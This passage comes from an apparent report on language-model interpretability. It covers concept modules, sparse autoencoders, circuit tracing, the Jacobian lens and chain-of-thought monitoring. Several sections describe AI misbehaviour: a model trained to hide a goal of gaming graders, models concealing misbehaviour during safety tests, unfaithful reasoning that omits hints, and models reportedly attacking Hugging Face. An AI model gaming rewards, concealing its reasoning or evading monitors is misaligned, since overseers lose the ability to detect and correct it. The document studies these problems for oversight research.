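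Not everything that worked in small models worked at full scale. The team gradually hid more of the text during training because this had seemed slightly better in small tests. In the full run, Steerling-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, peaked about halfway through and then fell by roughly a quarter. The named and unnamed concepts also began to overlap late in training, which had not happened in the small tests. Both problems are reasons for caution about extending the curves to much larger models.

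### Steerling-8B against its peers

After this first stage, Steerling-8B got 29.8 per cent on MMLU, not much better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The team then trained it further on better-chosen data, hiding less of the text. In a short trial, this raised the score to 41.6 per cent. Madsen and colleagues report that, after the full additional training, the model's average benchmark score was within about 10 per cent of the average for open models of similar size, which had used roughly two to sixteen times as much computing power.

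This comparison shows that a fairly capable language model can have a concept module, but it doesn't isolate how much the module reduces performance. Steerling-8B also had different training data and generated text by diffusion. It was trained with less computing power, which could explain much of the gap. On the team's own curve for ordinary next-token models, sixteen times as much computing power lowers the loss by about 15 per cent, although there is no simple way to convert this into a benchmark score.

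An average can also make a gap look small when models can get many of the points by guessing. If the peers scored 50 per cent on a four-choice test and Steerling-8B scored 45, its score would be 10 per cent lower than theirs. Guessing alone would score 25, so Steerling-8B would be 20 points above chance and the peers 25, a difference of 20 per cent.

The ability to change a model's behaviour through its concepts could make up for some lost capability, but Steerling-8B did not respond well at first. The team asked a language model to rate how strongly a chosen concept appeared in the text and how good the writing was, each from 0 to 2. Adding the concept's direction inside the model gave average scores of 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality. Naming the concept in the prompt gave 0.91 and 1.59, which was better overall. About a third of the concepts never became active inside the model,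 however strong the intervention. Training had not included such interventions, so the team added a stage that taught the model to respond to them.

### How much of the output people can read

The equation for h is always exactly true, however badly the concepts describe the model, because e is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. The equation helps explain a prediction only if e is small and the concepts mean what their names suggest.

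To measure the remainder, the team added up the sizes of the three contributions to a token's score, ignoring plus and minus signs, and calculated the share that came from the concepts. In the "goal" example, this share is (2.0 + 1.5) / 4.0, or 87.5 per cent. Steerling-8B's average was almost the same, at 87.6 per cent. But this figure includes the unnamed concepts. The named ones account for only half the score in the example, and their share in Steerling-8B could be much larger or smaller with the same 87.6 per cent average.

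The researchers tried removing the remainder in a smaller model, so that the concepts accounted for the whole score, but this reduced capability so much that they kept the remainder. Their experiments therefore show a trade-off between readability and capability. The module reduces capability only slightly, partly because the model can bypass it.

Even a named concept can contain information that its name doesn't indicate. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also contains information about gender. Someone could correctly calculate the concept's effect on the output and still misunderstand why the model wrote what it did.

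Finally, the module does not explain how the layers before it decide which concepts are present. If Steerling-8B wrongly detects sarcasm in a letter, a person may see that this affected the reply but not why the model made the mistake. The team says it does not claim that people can understand the entire model. The team also offers a search for training passages that resemble an output, but similarity does not show that those passages caused the output.

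### Is the trade-off an artefact of design?

Barbiero and colleagues, who called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability an artefact of design, start from a fact that seems to support it. A list of concepts calculated from a text can't contain more information about the next word than the text itself, and it usually contains less. If the model may combine the concepts only in simple ways, it may lose still more. They propose to recover the missing information by adding a remainder, subject to two rules:

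- The remainder must not affect how the readable part learns. If someone switches the remainder off after training, what is left should be the same as a readable model trained alone.
- Changing a concept must change the model's scores by the same amount whether or not the remainder is switched on.

They tested this idea on small language models trained on simple children's stories, with 623 concepts. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

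A model that used only the concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary opaque model. Models with a remainder did much better, and the version that followed the new rules came closest to the opaque model. The researchers say in their abstract that their models match opaque ones, but in the detailed results they say only that a remainder closes most of the gap. When they switched off the remainder in their best model, its perplexity rose to about that of the concepts-only model.

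This makes it hard to accept that the trade-off is merely an artefact. The complete model was nearly as capable as an opaque one, but most of that capability came from a part that people can't read. The trade-off still exists inside the model, where it depends on how much of the output comes from the concepts. The rules are still valuable because they prevent distortion of the readable part and make the effect of changing a concept easier to predict. Concepts had about twice as much effect on the output in the new design as in one with an unrestricted remainder.

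Better concepts might reduce the trade-off. The list of 623 concepts was short, and a longer or better-chosen one would presumably lose less information. But a longer list is also harder for a person to use, and automatic labels may be unreliable. Barbiero and colleagues tested three models that process both images and text, using a series of pictures in which a digit became steadily redder. The models often disagreed about which of two pictures was redder, and two of them sometimes changed their answer when the pictures swapped places. This shows that a concept's meaning can be unclear even when its name is clear, although the experiment did not test the labels used in Steerling-8B.

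The same researchers also examined Steerling-8B. Their work is a partial check from outside Guide Labs, although they thank two members of its team for comments. They left out the unnamed concepts and found that about 500 of the 33,000 named ones accounted for nearly all of the named concepts' influence on the model's predictions. Even 500 is too many for a person to work with easily. When they restricted the model to its 16 most active concepts, its predictions got worse. They also trained a small model with a similar design, and changing the strength of its concepts affected the output less than in the three other readable designs they tested.

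### What each design explains

Researchers describe all these models as interpretable, but they make different things analysable.

| Design | What people can follow | What stays opaque | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse network (Gao and colleagues) | each step of a few simple behaviours | most other behaviours, especially complex ones | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power for similar capability |
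| Concept module (Madsen and colleagues) | how much each named concept adds to a token's score | how the network detects concepts, what the unnamed ones mean, and the remainder | benchmark average within about 10% of peers that used more computing power |
| Concepts with a separate remainder (Barbiero and colleagues) | the effect of changing a named concept | how the network detects concepts, and the remainder | somewhat higher perplexity on simple stories |

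In the terms defined earlier, a sparse network is meant to be mechanically explained, while a concept module makes only the last step of a network decomposable. Neither makes a language model simulatable or comes with a proof of how the model will behave. Barbiero and colleagues point out that sparsity limits how a network computes but not what its parts mean. People still have to work out that a particular neuron detects brackets, whereas a concept module starts with named concepts and has to be trained to use the names correctly.

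The overheads in the table are therefore for different kinds of readability. The concept module adds little overhead because it leaves nearly all the computation unchanged, and its share of the parameters shrinks as models grow. The sparse network is designed to make the computation itself readable, and needs at least a hundred times as much computing power even for simple Python code. It is unclear whether that multiple would rise or fall in larger models, since Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep such models readable at much larger sizes. The overhead may already be small for someone who wants to know which subjects influenced an answer, but it is still very high for someone who wants to trace the whole computation.

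## Explaining a language model after it has been trained

Designers can avoid the expense of building a readable network by training an ordinary one and then finding out how it works. Studying the network doesn't change its weights, so it remains exactly as capable. Breiman recommended the same order of work for tabular data. If this approach could explain a whole language model at a reasonable cost, designers could have both capability and analysability, and the claim of practice would be false.

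Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a language model works after it has been trained. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

Rudin's objection to Breiman, that such explanations can be wrong about the model, applies here too. People may understand only a fraction of the model, so the relevant evidence is evidence of how complete and faithful the explanations are.

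### More features than units

Researchers first tried to explain networks one neuron at a time. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2015 and 2016 that found single neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Most neurons in a language model are harder to explain because they respond to several unrelated things.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own direction, which is a pattern of activity across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns.

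Even two units can represent three features. Feature A could have the direction (1, 0), B the direction (−0.5, 0.87) and C the direction (−0.5, −0.87), so the three directions are 120 degrees apart. The units' activity is the sum of the directions of the features present. To read off a feature, we multiply the activity by the feature's direction entry by entry, add the results, and replace a negative total with zero.

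| Features present | Activity of the two units | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are right when one feature is present, too weak when two are, and useless when three are. The first unit has no clear meaning because it rises with A and falls with B or C.

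Larger networks have room for many more features. Two random directions in a list of 1,000 numbers typically overlap by about 0.03, compared with 0.5 in the example, so such a list can hold many more than 1,000 features if only a few are present at once. Language fits this condition because most features are absent from most sentences. A network that gave every feature its own unit would need far more units, which helps to explain why readable networks need more computing resources.

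### Splitting activity into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that people train to undo superposition. It takes the model's activity at one point, a list of numbers x, and calculates a strength for each of a very large number of features. It then tries to rebuild x from those strengths:

aᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction (with length 1), and eᵢ and bᵢ determine when it is active. In the simplest version, training adjusts all of these to reduce

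|x − x̂|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activity. The second is a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero, so only a few features account for any one token. Researchers then collect the passages on which a feature is most active, and a person or another language model names the feature.

A higher λ leaves fewer active features, which makes the explanation easier to read but the rebuilt activity less accurate. This trade-off is in the explanation and does not change the model.

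The penalty also affects which features the method finds. When A and B are both present in the two-unit example, the autoencoder can represent the activity as A plus B, at a penalty of 2λ, or as one new feature in the direction (0.5, 0.87), at a penalty of λ. If A and B often occur together, the combined feature gives a lower total penalty, even if the model uses A and B separately. Barez and colleagues list other known problems, including duplicate features, features that are never active, and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

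In 2024 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4, then one of the most capable models, by training an autoencoder with 16 million features (*Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*). When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. OpenAI thought a full map of such a model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features.

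Rebuilding GPT-4's activity from 16 million features weakens the model. The loss in performance looks like the overhead of a sparse network, but nobody would deploy the weakened GPT-4. The loss indicates how much of the model's skill depends on activity that the features leave out. It understates how much people failed to understand, because a feature helps to rebuild the activity even if nobody can say what the feature means.

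### Tracing one answer

A list of active features shows what information is present, but not how the model uses it. In March 2025 Anthropic published a way to trace the steps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released the previous October. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to one output and how strongly each affected the next. To make one, the researchers do the following:

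1. They train a substitute for the layers that process each token separately. An autoencoder copies activity, but this substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, imitates what the layers do to their input. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The one for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They run the model on a single prompt and record which features are active. Where the substitute's output differs from the real one, they add the difference back as an "error node", which has no interpretation. They also copy the attention weights from the original model, so the final output matches exactly.
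3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one.
4. They delete the features and connections that have little effect on the output.
5. They group related features by hand and label the groups.
6. They suppress or add features in the original model and check that its output changes as the graph predicts.

The third step is simple arithmetic because, once the attention weights are fixed, a feature's input is a sum of contributions, each equal to the strength of an earlier feature multiplied by a weight. Suppose a feature that makes the model output "Austin" receives 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 from a Texas feature, 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 from a feature for naming capitals, and 0.3 from an error node. Its total input is 2.7, of which the error node's 0.3, or 11 per cent, is unexplained.

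Lindsey and colleagues used this method to find out how Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could have memorised the answer or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph showed a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model produced other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it completed the sentence with "Sacramento".

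They also found signs of planning. Before Haiku wrote the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". But they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, and they couldn't tell whether the model had written the rest without planning or their tools had missed the planning.

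These explanations are mechanical in the sense defined earlier, at least for single answers, and they predict what happens when someone intervenes. They also explain a model that Anthropic was selling at the time, rather than a small one trained to be readable.

### How much the explanation leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this share is hard to quantify, and it depends on what they found satisfying. They also say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

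Ameisen and colleagues give more exact measures, many of them for a smaller model with 18 layers. In one test, they removed the error nodes and ran the substitute on its own. Its most likely next token matched the original's on half of the prompts. The test used only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. The test is demanding because errors build up from layer to layer. If ten steps were each 90 per cent reliable and failed independently, all ten would succeed only about 35 per cent of the time.

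Another measure is the share of the important features' input that comes from other features and not from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues call this the completeness score, and it falls as they prune the graph to make it readable. For one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, they report:

| Nodes kept in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
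| 27 | 0.58 |

A person can study 27 nodes in an afternoon, but they account for little more than half of what matters. The larger graph is one and a half times as complete but has almost nine times as many nodes. Even for a single acronym, a small explanation is quite incomplete.

The method also leaves out attention. The graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. In the acronym example, the word "National" seemed to have almost no influence, possibly because it acted mainly through attention.

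A graph can be unfaithful as well as incomplete. *Circuit Tracing* compares two kinds of substitute on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduces them to features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. But if Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers in the model itself, the shorter graph does not show this.

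*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the danger in a toy model whose real workings are known. Suppose a network computes X from its input and then Y from X. A transcoder can leave out the middle step and connect the input directly to Y. This gives the same answers with fewer active features, so the penalty for active features can favour it. Someone who used this explanation to predict what happens when X changes would be wrong. Preliminary evidence from real language models suggests that the graphs are easier to read partly because they are less faithful to how the model works.

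Testing an explanation on the original model is the best protection. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the explained version and made the same changes in the 18-layer model. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over the following layers. An attribution graph is therefore better evidence for a nearby step than for a long chain of steps, unless someone has tested the chain.

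### Reading the words a model is ready to use

Researchers can use a newer method, the Jacobian lens, to look for the concepts a model is using at a given moment, without tracing every step. Gurnee and colleagues published it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. "Jacobian" is the mathematical name for a table of slopes.

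To build the lens for one layer, they measure how a very small change in the activity at that layer would change the activity at the last layer, for the same token and all later ones. They average the results over 1,000 prompts to get a table J. If h is the activity in the middle of the model, then, apart from a rescaling step,

scores = W × J × h

where W is the model's own table for turning its final activity into a score for each possible token. The highest scores belong to the words that this activity generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. When the researchers told Sonnet to evaluate 3² − 2 mentally while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, the lens gave "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither number appeared in the output.

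Typically, only about 25 of these words are strongly active at once, and together they account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity. But when the researchers removed the strongest ones over a wide range of layers, the model's accuracy on questions that need two steps of reasoning fell almost to zero, and its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The model could still judge whether a review was positive, find answers in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, and its performance on maths problems fell less when it could write out its steps.

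The share of a model's activity that a method explains is a poor guide to how much of the model's ability it explains. The GPT-4 autoencoder was meant to rebuild all the activity at one layer, but without the small part it missed, the model performed like one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The Jacobian lens captures less than a tenth of the activity, but that part carries much of the model's reasoning.

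*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the lens missed most of the knowledge that Sonnet uses to write Spanish. While Sonnet was reading a Spanish passage, researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the part of the model's activity that the lens can read. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

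Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, whose weights are public. This is valuable because most of the other evidence comes from Anthropic's researchers studying Anthropic's models. Nanda points out that the lens finds the variables a model stores, but not the algorithm that computes them. He also expects it to miss some important concepts and to give false alarms.

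Gurnee and colleagues report several limits. The basic lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them. Readings from the first third of the layers are mostly meaningless, and the researchers can't make sense of some later ones.

### One behaviour and a whole model

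An attribution graph explains why a model produced one token in response to one prompt. Explaining a behaviour requires more, because a model may do the same thing for different reasons in different cases. Lindsey and colleagues found a clear example in a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The goal was to get high scores from the automatic graders used in training by exploiting their known biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate.

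The researchers found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 of the short chats they tested, but only once when the same questions were not laid out as a chat. Suppressing this and related features reduced the chance of the model adding an unrequested verse to a poem from about 48 to 12 per cent. However, these features did not fully explain the model's odd behaviour. When it recommended chocolate for soup, most of the influence came from other features, including ones for herbs. Training had apparently also given it a separate tendency to mention chocolate whenever it discussed recipes.

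Researchers have explained how a model handles some whole families of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues studied all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found features that work together on any of these sums. For 36 + 59, some features estimate the rough size of the answer, while others in effect store the fact that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combines the two to get 95. This worked because sums are a narrow subject, so the researchers could leave out every feature that sums don't use. Across all subjects, the connections between features were often harder to interpret, because features that share units can interfere with one another.

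The difference between explaining one behaviour and explaining a whole model matters most when researchers want to show that something is absent. One example is enough to show that a model can plan a rhyme, but showing that it has no hidden goal would require ruling out every mechanism that might contain one, including those inside the error nodes. Even a perfect explanation of a quarter of a model's answers would be little evidence that the model has no hidden goal, particularly if the mechanisms that are hardest to read are also the most important.

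### Does readability fall, rise and fall again?

In *Chris Olah's Views on AGI Safety* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger reported a conjecture by Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, about whether more capable models are harder to explain. Olah suggested that very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat better ones are harder because they are too weak to learn clear concepts and rely on confused ones. As models improve further, they learn crisp concepts like those people use and become easier to understand again. Models that surpass people may use increasingly alien concepts, which would make them harder to understand.

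Some evidence supports the first fall. People can follow a short linear formula but not a small neural network. When Gao and colleagues trained their sparse models for longer, the models predicted better but their circuits generally grew. Neither result shows that the concepts became confused, and the larger circuits may simply do more.

There is some evidence that models become easier to read as they get larger or more capable. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used more features that represent the same idea in different languages than a smaller, less capable model did. Ameisen and colleagues thought Haiku's features were often richer than those of their 18-layer model. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, larger models were more likely to show a concept in the lens after being told to think about it. Madsen and colleagues found that their concept models became more readable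 with size, although they had trained the models to be readable.

Other measurements suggest the opposite. The largest transcoder for Haiku had three times as many features as the one for the 18-layer model, but it left an average error of 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent. Haiku, the more capable model, may have clearer concepts but be harder to describe completely because it has so many more of them. Olah's conjecture is about the quality of the concepts, so it could be right even if complete explanations require steadily more resources.

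Almost nothing is known about the last fall in interpretability. The best evidence comes from AlphaZero, but Schut and colleagues taught grandmasters only the ideas that another network had been able to learn. The Jacobian lens has a similar bias, because it can describe activity only in words people already use. If a model had a concept with no human name, the lens would give a scattered list of words or nothing recognisable. Gurnee and colleagues see some unreadable lists, but can't tell whether they are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or something people fail to recognise.

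Testing the conjecture properly would require applying one method, with comparable effort, to models that differ only in capability. The studies so far used different models and measures, so they support parts of the curve but do not establish its shape.

### Should anyone attempt a full explanation?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a race between understanding models and making them more capable. He thought systems with the combined abilities of a "country of geniuses" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it unacceptable for people to know so little about how such systems work. Anthropic's goal was to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, much as doctors do with a brain scan.

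Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied a few weeks later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that a model which takes up terabytes can't be condensed into an account short enough for a person to grasp. They also pointed out that few of the celebrated interpretability methods of the previous decade had proved useful in practice. People who study other complex systems, such as the weather, look for large-scale patterns and don't try to follow every part. Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted interpretability researchers to do the same, and to study how a model represents concepts across many neurons.

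Their argument from size resembles the argument for Dyson's third law and has the same weakness, because people can understand a large system through its layers or parts. Whether trained networks have enough of that structure is an empirical question. Their argument from the record of past attempts is stronger. After years of work by well-funded teams, the best tracing method gave satisfying results on about a quarter of prompts, and its developers chose which examples to publish.

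In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers reported that in their experiments sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, a simple weighted sum of the model's activity trained to detect one property. They then gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. In December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described their move from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to pursuing partial goals that they could test on practical tasks. Barez and colleagues now treat "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability as separate branches of the field.

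A probe can detect only what someone thought to look for, and the information it finds may be present in the model without affecting what the model does. The Jacobian lens is better in both respects. In the model with the hidden goal, it produced the words "reward" and "bias" without anyone searching for them. It also sometimes produced "fake" or "fictional" when a model was undergoing a safety test, and removing those words could lead the model to misbehave in ways it had concealed. Such results can help a company decide whether to trust a test, without requiring a full explanation of the model.

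The three positions are closer than their titles suggest. Amodei's goal for 2027 was to detect problems, which requires much less than full reverse engineering. Hendrycks and Hiscott object mainly to working upwards from the smallest parts. The three positions differ on how reliable partial methods can become. Nanda wrote in 2026 that he did not expect the Jacobian lens to reliably flag everything important, and that hardly any existing method meets that standard. With 2027 a few months away, this suggests that Anthropic's goal is still distant.

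### When machines do the explaining

People have done much of this work by hand, which limits how much they can explain. At one minute each, naming the 30 million features in Haiku's transcoder would take one person 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. Language models already name features and rate how easy they are to interpret, and researchers hope they will eventually trace circuits and test explanations too. Barez and colleagues treat automation as another branch of the field, with its own risks and proposed safeguards.

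Automation could greatly reduce the labour of explaining a model, but would not by itself make the explanations more faithful. An automated researcher that relied on cross-layer transcoders would make the same mistakes about skipped steps much faster, and could produce more plausible explanations than people have time to check.

Explanations are often easier to check than to find. A person might need months to discover that Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step, but once a machine has suggested it, she can replace Texas with California inside the model and see whether the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento. Each test covers one step. A machine could test millions of steps and report a success rate, but people would have to trust its choice of tests or check a random sample themselves.

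Ameisen and colleagues remark in passing that it might one day be enough for features to be interpretable to an AI. An explanation that only a machine can follow would not be mechanical in the sense used here, because people could not reason with its concepts. Barbiero and colleagues' definition of interpretability is more flexible because it depends on the user, so the same network could be interpretable to a machine with millions of concepts and opaque to all the people who built it.

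The old claim is about the designers, who would still gain something from such a machine. They could ask it whether the model will refuse a given request, or which change to the weights would remove a fault, and then test the answers. The model would become more predictable and easier to repair, although its designers would understand it no better. But wherever they couldn't check the answers, they would depend on the second machine's honesty and competence. If that machine were as complicated as the model, it would also be just as hard to explain.

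## Reasoning that a model writes out in words

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people can read this chain of thought without special tools. For instance, a model looking for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21 might write that 5 and 5 add up to 10 but multiply to 25, and then find that 3 and 7 meet both conditions.

Writing out the steps also makes models more capable. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.2, a small language model with three billion parameters, to solve school maths problems. The version that answered immediately got 38.3 per cent of the test problems right, and the version that wrote out its steps got 71.5 per cent. Unlike sparsity, chain of thought made models both more capable and easier to follow, so it looked like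 an exception to the claim of practice.

### Why writing helps

A transformer processes each token in a fixed number of layers, and a result from a late layer can't go back to an earlier one. But if the model writes the result down, it can read that text back in from the first layer and continue the calculation. A model with 50 layers can do at most 50 layers of calculation in a row before it writes a token, but about 10,000 if it writes 200 tokens.

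*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, argues that on hard enough tasks a transformer has to write out some of its reasoning, using the text as working memory. People can usually understand this text because the model learned to write from human language. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even though they don't need to.

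Developers now train reasoning models to write out their reasoning at length. Training usually rewards a model for reaching the right answer and ignores what it wrote on the way, so the model has no direct incentive to make its chain of thought look good. Korbak and colleagues report that models that exploit a flaw in their training or manipulate data often write plainly that they are doing so. Investigators relied on such text after OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford called it one of the only ways they could piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*).

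### What the text makes analysable

At best, chain of thought gives a mechanical explanation of one answer at a time. It also allows limited prediction, since someone who reads a plan before the model carries it out may be able to stop it. Researchers use the word monitorability for how well a reader of the chain of thought, usually another language model, can predict or detect properties of the model's behaviour. Chain of thought does not make a model simulatable, decomposable or provable. A person still can't work through the network by hand, and the text doesn't show how the layers chose each word.

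*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures two components of monitorability. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A language model rated both, and several leading models of the time scored highly on them when tested on difficult benchmarks.

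A chain of thought can be clear and complete but still unfaithful. If Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had worked out 36 + 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying 1, the arithmetic would be correct, but the text would not describe the network's method, which combines a rough estimate of the sum with a stored last digit.

### Do models mention what influenced them?

Researchers can test for one kind of unfaithfulness by giving a model a hint and checking whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. The six kinds of hint included some that played on a model's tendency to agree with people and some that offered information obtained unethically. The experiment took 41,832 runs, exactly enough for each model to answer every question once without a hint and once with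 each kind of hint.

Young measured how often a model's chain of thought acknowledged the influence of a hint that had changed its answer. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so even the best model left out the hint's influence in about one case in ten. The rate also varied by type of hint, from 53.9 per cent for hints that appealed to agreeableness to 35.5 per cent for those that appealed to consistency. Earlier tests had found rates as low as 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

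These figures may make the models look less faithful than they were. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a 2025 reply to such tests, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. If a model reads that a Stanford professor favours answer B, it might look for arguments for B, find a good one and write it down. Its text would be incomplete but not false. Some answers also change by chance. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 100 questions, but would have switched on 20 of them without the hint. If it mentions the hint on the other 80, it has left nothing out, but it scores only 80 per cent.

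A model may also be able to answer many multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning. Korbak and colleagues were more hopeful about monitoring on tasks where the model needs written reasoning, but *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitoring sometimes fails on those tasks too, although it studied only harmless behaviour.

### The price of readable reasoning

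Training a model only to get answers right can make its solutions harder to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using models from the GPT-4 family and school maths problems. People with limited time found it hard to judge whether the solutions were correct. The researchers then trained a model with a reward that also depended on whether a smaller model, the verifier, accepted its solution. They trained the verifier on both honest and misleading solutions so that it would not accept a solution just because it looked convincing.

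A model trained to write solutions that are easy to check solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness, although people became better at judging its solutions. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that it solved 60 per cent of the problems, compared with 80 per cent for the other model. The difference is an example of a legibility tax, the capability that a model loses through this kind of training.

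Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver, trained only to get the right answer, writes a solution, and a translator rewrites it in a form that a small verifier can check. The solver got 57.0 per cent of 1,024 test problems right, and the translator got 56.9 per cent. When they trained a single model in much the same way as Kirchner and colleagues, it got only 22.3 per cent. Kim and Lee suggest that it may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its solution.

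This is a promising way to get checkable answers without losing accuracy, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also call a translation faithful if it has the same answer as the original, even if it gives reasons the solver never used. Readers therefore learn very little from the translations about how the solver works.

Developers can also pay for readability through higher running costs. In 2025 OpenAI researchers pointed out that a smaller model that reasons for longer may match a larger one that reasons briefly, and be easier to monitor, but use more computing power in total. They called this extra cost the monitorability tax. As a share of the larger model's running cost, it is

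tax = (tokens ratio × cost ratio) − 1

where the tokens ratio is the number of tokens the smaller model writes for each one the larger model writes, and the cost ratio is the smaller model's cost per token divided by the larger model's.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models give a rough idea of the first ratio. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, reported in September 2026 that the smaller Luna used 80 per cent more tokens than the larger Sol for similar performance. If, hypothetically, a Luna token cost 70 per cent as much as a Sol token, the tax would be 1.8 × 0.7 − 1, or 26 per cent. If it cost 40 per cent as much, Luna would be 28 per cent cheaper and there would be no tax, though users might have to wait longer for an answer. The two models would cost the same to run if a Luna token cost about 56 per cent as much as a Sol token.

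This example covers only the cost, because Raschka did not measure whether Luna was easier to monitor. He used it to argue that a model that writes less is not necessarily less interpretable, since a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. The evidence on length is mixed. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. But DiffusionGemma, which generates text by diffusion, wrote less than the corresponding standard Gemma model on every monitorability test and was about as easy to monitor. The researchers still suspect that it sometimes reasons in ways the text does not show.

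More capable models are not consistently easier or harder to monitor either. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) compared versions of small models from different points in training. In maths, the more capable versions tended to be easier to monitor for one model and harder for another. How much capability a model loses by keeping its reasoning readable therefore seems to depend on the model and how its developers train it, and some models may lose none.

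### Reasoning in lists of numbers

Developers could avoid the computation needed for a long chain of thought by letting a model reason without words. When an ordinary model writes a token, it reduces the long list of numbers from its last layer to a single choice from its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, this choice can carry at most 17 bits of information. A model that reasons in internal vectors feeds the list of numbers back into the network instead. It can therefore pass on much more information, but people can't read the numbers like a sentence.

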